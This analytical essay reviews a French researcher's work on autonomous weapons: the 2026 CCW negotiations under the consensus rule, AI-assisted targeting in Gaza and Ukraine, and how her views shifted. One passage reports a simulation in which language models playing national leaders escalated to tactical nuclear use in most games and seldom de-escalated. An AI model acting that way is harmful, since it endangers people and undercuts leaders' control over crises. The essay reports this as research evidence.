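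Bode and Huelss agree with de Rochegonde that arguments over definitions slowed the talks, but they explain the problem differently. Some government experts dispute whether "fully" autonomous weapons exist or ever will, and Bode and Huelss think this dispute avoids the problem of weapons that gain autonomy gradually. The criticism also applies to de Rochegonde's narrow definition. If only a weapon that nobody can yet build counts as autonomous, regulation always seems premature, and weapons like Harpy stay outside the discussion.

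The GGE's text of September 2026 gives Bode and Huelss's argument some support. Many of its conditions resemble what careful armed forces already do with missile defences, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the ICRC complained in a working paper that the group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. A proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable behaviour did not make it into the text despite wide support. But bargaining under the consensus rule could have produced the same result without any change in norms. And if military practice had already settled what is acceptable, it is hard to see why so many governments were still asking for new law. Bode and Huelss could answer that most of those governments do not use the weapons, so their opinion influences practice less.

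### How the consensus rule worked in November 2026

Five states voted against the October resolution but could not stop it, whereas one objection was enough to block agreement at the CCW review conference three weeks later.

Under consensus, a state can block a text without rejecting it outright. A delegation objects to a word, and the disputed passage goes into square brackets. The supporters know the whole decision will fail if the objection stands, so they offer something weaker, which the delegation can also object to. Those who want a result make most of the concessions because the objector is willing to accept no result.

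Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the successive versions:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, the operative parts were all in brackets. "Consider and formulate" was a possible substitute for "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
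- During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions dropped at the end, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold criticizes the outcome and wants states to pursue a treaty elsewhere, but The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also describes hours of argument over a few words and an outcome weakened by Russian opposition. The official final document, due to appear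 as CCW/CONF.VII/11, does not name the states that objected, but it records that the parties failed to adopt even an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

In a working paper on 4 November, the United States had called for a non-binding document that states could apply at once and revise as the technology changed. It saw no proven need for new legal limits. It proposed a five-year mandate, with a first version of the document by the end of 2029. Because Russia was objecting to any negotiation, the United States may have needed little effort to prevent one.

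The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The parties told the GGE to draw up an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how humanitarian law applies to the weapons and how states should carry it out. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and will report to the parties in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The 2028 deadline matches the proposal most states had backed, and the ten days a year match the American proposal.

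Whether this counts as a stall is debatable. The previous mandate, from 2023, covered only "elements of an instrument", while the new one covers the instrument itself. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". But the GGE must adopt its report by consensus, and the parties will then need consensus to act on it, so an opponent of binding rules will have at least two more chances to block them.

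On the last night, delegates fought over whether to negotiate, whether the result would bind them, and whether it would forbid anything. None of the disputed wording concerned the meaning of autonomy. This fits an explanation based on military interests better than one based on definitions. The consensus rule allowed those interests to block regulation, but it did not create them. Under the same rule, the parties banned blinding lasers in 1995, once the United States had dropped its opposition.

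### The alternative of leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate through the General Assembly or in a separate process, as states did for mines and cluster munitions. No single state could then remove the word "negotiate", and a majority could adopt the bans that the GGE left out. Around 100 governments favour binding rules, so there would be enough participants.

The obvious drawback is that the main military powers would probably not take part. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that rules are effective only if states with advanced technology participate. 日本時事新聞 writes that a treaty without Russia, North Korea and China would restrict Japan but not these three neighbours.

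A CCW protocol, like a treaty made outside the CCW, binds only the states that join it, so Russia could let one pass and never ratify it. The harm to objectors from letting a treaty come into existence is mostly political. A treaty gives other governments and campaigners a standard to hold them to, and it can make allies reluctant to buy the weapons or take part in operations that use them. Some scholars credit the mine treaty with changing the conduct of states that never joined. That influence has limits when governments feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

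Keeping the talks in Geneva involves the major powers in the drafting, so they may accept the result, but it also lets them decide how weak it will be. A separate treaty could be stronger and quicker to conclude, but the states that drafted it would have to hope that it eventually influenced the armies of countries that had refused to sign.

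## How did the research shape the author's later writing?

De Roucy-Rochegonde published her first book with Presses universitaires de France in October 2024. It may have grown out of the thesis, but neither its library record nor her biographies connect the two. In the speaker biographies for the 2025 talk on Gaza and Ukraine, the organisers describe Amélie Férey's book on targeted killing as the product of a doctorate, but list de Roucy-Rochegonde's doctorate and book separately. That may only reflect how each speaker drafted her biography. Evidence of a link between the thesis and the later work therefore has to come from comparing texts, mainly with *Deus ex machina*, the study she wrote as a doctoral student.

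### The 2024 book

In 342 pages, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle*, deals with military robots that can use force on their own initiative. The summary in the French defence ministry's digital library consists mostly of questions:

- Can people fully control weapons that keep their own side out of danger?
- How do the weapons affect the people who use them, the adversaries who face them, and the relationship between attacker and attacked?
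- Do they change relations between states, or between a state and its citizens?
- Are they compatible with the law of war?

In her January 2020 paper, she asked only the last of these questions. The library lists the book under five subject headings, none of which concerns law or arms control, though one is the moral aspect of war. If the book is based on a thesis about regulation, she probably broadened it a good deal for publication.

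Independent reviews are hard to find, and the summary doesn't answer the questions it raises. De Roucy-Rochegonde answers most of them in her articles from 2024 and 2026, though she may argue differently in the book.

### Gaza and Ukraine

In *From Ukraine to Gaza*, published a month before the book, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024) argued that AI lets armies target more people, faster and more cheaply, and that its military use urgently needs regulation.

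They describe how the Ukrainian army uses AI to make up for its shortage of weapons and troops. When jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator, AI lets the drone continue its mission. The army also uses Skykit, a mobile intelligence centre built on software from the American company Palantir. Skykit analyses satellite images and produces strike plans that soldiers can carry out without contacting the chain of command. France requires SALIA to stay under command, so it would have trouble accepting this.

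The evidence from Gaza matters more to their argument. Much of it comes from reporting by the Israeli magazine +972 on two programs. Lavender estimates the probability that a Gazan belongs to an armed group by comparing the person's communication habits, such as frequently changing phone numbers, with those of known members. Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a targeted person returns home, where civilians may also be present.

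Like members of armed groups, journalists and human rights activists changed phones often. So did people who had fled the bombing, who used any phone they could find to reach their families. Officers reportedly took twenty seconds to check a name, although the system had an error rate of 10%. At that pace one officer could approve 180 names an hour, including about eighteen mistakes if the check caught none. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde present twenty seconds as the general practice, but Meron Rapoport, the journalist they quote, gave it as the maximum "in some cases".

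A person approved each target, but the article concludes that having a human formally in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. An officer who has twenty seconds to decide, does not know which data led to the recommendation and tends to trust the software can do little except agree.

The article acknowledges that software was only part of the problem. Officers were under great pressure to retaliate after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Israeli targeting doctrine allowed extensive civilian harm. A longer check might have caught mistaken identities but would not have changed how many bystanders commanders were willing to put at risk.

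Much of the 2024 article's technical background comes from *Deus ex machina*. Both texts describe an Israeli drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 in nearly the same words, and both warn that weapons running on software are open to hacking. Both also wrongly date the expression "artificial intelligence" to 1965, although the computer scientist John McCarthy had used it in a research proposal ten years earlier. But in 2022 de Rochegonde treated swarms as a reason for French forces to step up their own work, while the 2024 article ends with a call for regulation.

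### A wider subject

In Ifri's profile of her as a doctoral student, autonomous weapons came first among her interests. AI governance comes first in the current one.

In February 2025 Ifri published *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, which argues that countries need to harmonise their governance of AI. It presents that month's AI summit in Paris as a chance to agree on a global framework. Ifri lists the study on her page without naming an author. It lists *Deus ex machina* and her article with Férey in the same way, so the study is probably hers, though she may have had a co-author. Like the Geneva talks, the study concerns governments trying to agree on rules for a technology over which they compete, but it covers AI as a whole. She has also co-written work on the electricity demand of data centres and on European defence start-ups, which is further from her doctoral interests.

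She returned to the violence of autonomous weapons at the talk in October 2025. The organisers' summary blames AI and drones for marginalising people and speeding up destruction. It closely matches the 2024 article, which is on their reading list. On 2 November 2026, four days after the General Assembly committee's vote, she was a guest on the France Culture radio programme *Cultures monde*. Ifri's *Armes autonomes, un sursaut contre les "robots tueurs"?* introduces the subject as a choice between an ethical imperative and strategic calculation.

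### Does AI change the nature of war?

In her September 2026 article, de Roucy-Rochegonde starts from the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between the character of war, which changes with its weapons, and its nature, which stays the same. By nature, war is two sides trying to impose their will on each other by force, for a political purpose.

She first gives the case for continuity. The fighting in Ukraine resembles the Somme, with artillery duels along trenches and barbed wire. Weapons have put more and more distance between fighters and their targets since the sling. A church council tried to ban the crossbow in 1139 as hateful to God. People wrongly expected the machine gun, the aeroplane and the atomic bomb to end war as they knew it.

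She thinks AI does change the nature of war, because it changes the people who fight. In her view, war is an act of human will, and that will counts for less if officers merely approve what a system proposes. She cites research on "cognitive offloading", or handing mental tasks to machines, which she says weakens people's ability to do those tasks. Regular users of satellite navigation, for example, make less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. She is extrapolating when she applies this research to a commander's judgement.

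She also worries about the moral basis of killing in war. Following Albert Camus, she argues that only someone prepared to die may kill, so soldiers may kill each other only because both sides risk death. A robot doesn't run that risk, but neither does a bomber crew whose enemy has no air defences. The rifle and the radio also changed the people who used them. If those changes left the nature of war intact, she needs a further reason to think that AI changes it.

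Her main case on responsibility is the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the American-Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026. The strike killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed it to outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged as such. De Roucy-Rochegonde asks whether the operator, the engineer or the supplier of the old data should answer for the deaths. She borrows the philosopher Robert Sparrow's idea of a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no identifiable person can fully answer for it. The case is an imperfect example because courts could still hold the people who authorised the strike responsible, and old information caused such disasters before AI. American officials blamed outdated maps when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

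Her answer on relations between states focuses mostly on speed. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to hesitate and retreat. If two powers with equally advanced AI fought each other, their systems might respond to each other in seconds. She cites an experiment in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons featured in 95% of the games, and the models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18% of the time. A language model playing a national leader is very different from the software in a drone, so the experiment is better evidence about AI advice to leaders than about autonomous weapons.

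She adds that states now depend on private suppliers. In March 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on the military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks the company in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability. The designation could equally show that a government can punish a supplier that refuses.

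Anthony King, a British scholar of war, reaches a calmer conclusion in a 2025 book. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, he argues that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants, and that armed forces will use it mainly to process data. His evidence includes interviews with 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies, according to India's World's *AI, Automation, and War*. These people know how their organisations use AI, but they also have reasons to present it as under control. King and de Roucy-Rochegonde could agree on many of the facts, since Lavender processes data and leaves the decision to an officer, but they disagree about how much the officer's decision matters.

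### The judgements of 2022 and 2026

In 2022 de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that the development of fully autonomous weapons was "neither desired nor possible at this time", and considered them unlikely by 2040. Her 2026 article opens with an introductory note, possibly written by the journal's editors, warning that humans may rapidly lose control of whole areas of military operations. In the article itself, she makes the narrower claim that a person in the loop may have only "residual" control, in practice a veto.

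The 2022 forecast was also less firm than the date of 2040 suggests. In the summary of the same study, she wrote that lethal autonomous weapons could soon arrive on the battlefield.

The technology has changed since 2022, when she thought image recognition was too unreliable for weapons. Her 2026 article cites Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. She doesn't question his account, although a manufacturer has an interest in reporting impressive results. If the account is accurate, engineers took about two years to build something she had not expected to see for nearly two decades.

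It would also mean that somebody wanted such weapons. She had partly anticipated this in *Deus ex machina*, where she wrote that a technologically advanced state might use them if it was cornered or outnumbered. She was thinking of France's potential adversaries, but the description fits Ukraine.

She also uses the word "autonomous" more loosely than she did. By her 2022 definition, a drone that searched an area and attacked anything resembling a soldier would be automated, not autonomous, unless it could also cope with the unexpected. In 2026 she calls the Ukrainian systems "entirely autonomous" without applying that test. This is closer to ordinary usage. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026), for example, describes autonomy as already present at every stage from observation to the strike. Her forecast may therefore have failed partly because her definition loosened, but her article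 gives too little detail about the drones to tell.

Much of the 2026 warning concerns systems with a person in the loop, so new weapons and looser wording don't fully explain it. During the campaign against Iran, the American program Maven helped forces strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours. A program that recommends targets for a person to approve would not count as autonomous under her 2022 definition, however little that person contributes.

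The biggest change is that she trusts the person in the loop less. In 2022, officers assured her that commanders would always keep the authority to choose and approve targets, and she wrote that no military leader would accept losing control of the machine. She already warned about excessive trust in machines, but mainly as a problem for training, doctrine and verification to solve. The Israeli experience seems to have convinced her that a human check can be formally required and still do very little.

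Her treatment of speed changed in the same way. In 2022 she considered autonomy indispensable because operations were becoming too fast for human reactions. In 2026 she presents that speed as a danger, since a commander who stops to consult a human falls behind. The difference in readership may partly explain the change, as *Deus ex machina* advised the French armed forces on what to develop, while the 2026 article is an essay on the philosophy of war.

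### What she proposes

Her proposals are less developed than her warnings. The 2024 article calls for arms control but does not specify whether that should mean a ban or limits, or whether the CCW or another forum should handle it. The 2025 study favours a global framework for AI in general, and the 2026 article makes no proposal. Her most specific safeguards for weapons are still those she endorsed in 2022, when she wrote that limits on area, time, targets and types of weapon could keep France's use of autonomy lawful.

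Her evidence from Gaza suggests that such limits are not enough. A rule requiring only a person in the loop would have permitted the twenty-second check. A useful rule would have to give that person enough time and information to judge the target, and real freedom to refuse.

Regulation would also have to cover software that recommends targets. The definition that delegations agreed on in September 2026 covers weapons that can engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it would probably exclude Lavender. Even if the text due by 2028 uses that definition and becomes binding, it might not affect the practices that alarmed her in Gaza.

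*Deus ex machina* contains the most serious objection to stricter rules. De Rochegonde wrote that French forces might face highly autonomous weapons because not all countries accept France's ethical limits. An army that gives officers ten minutes to check a target will be slower than one that gives them twenty seconds. Armed groups could also ignore the rules. Her 2026 article reports that 469 of them used drones in attacks in 2025, whereas only ten had access to armed drones in 2010. She answered the objection in 2022 by saying that France should renounce SALA and develop SALIA. She openly acknowledged that this distinction let France get round ethical obstacles and stay in the technological race.

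The objection is strong for defence against missiles or drone swarms, where a few seconds can decide whether a ship survives. It is much weaker for a system that helps officers find people in their homes. Taking a few more minutes to check a name would rarely lose a battle, and approving targets quickly brings little military benefit if many are wrong. Rival powers also share an interest in preventing their machines from escalating a crisis before leaders can step in, but each would have to trust the others to keep a human check that outsiders could not easily see.
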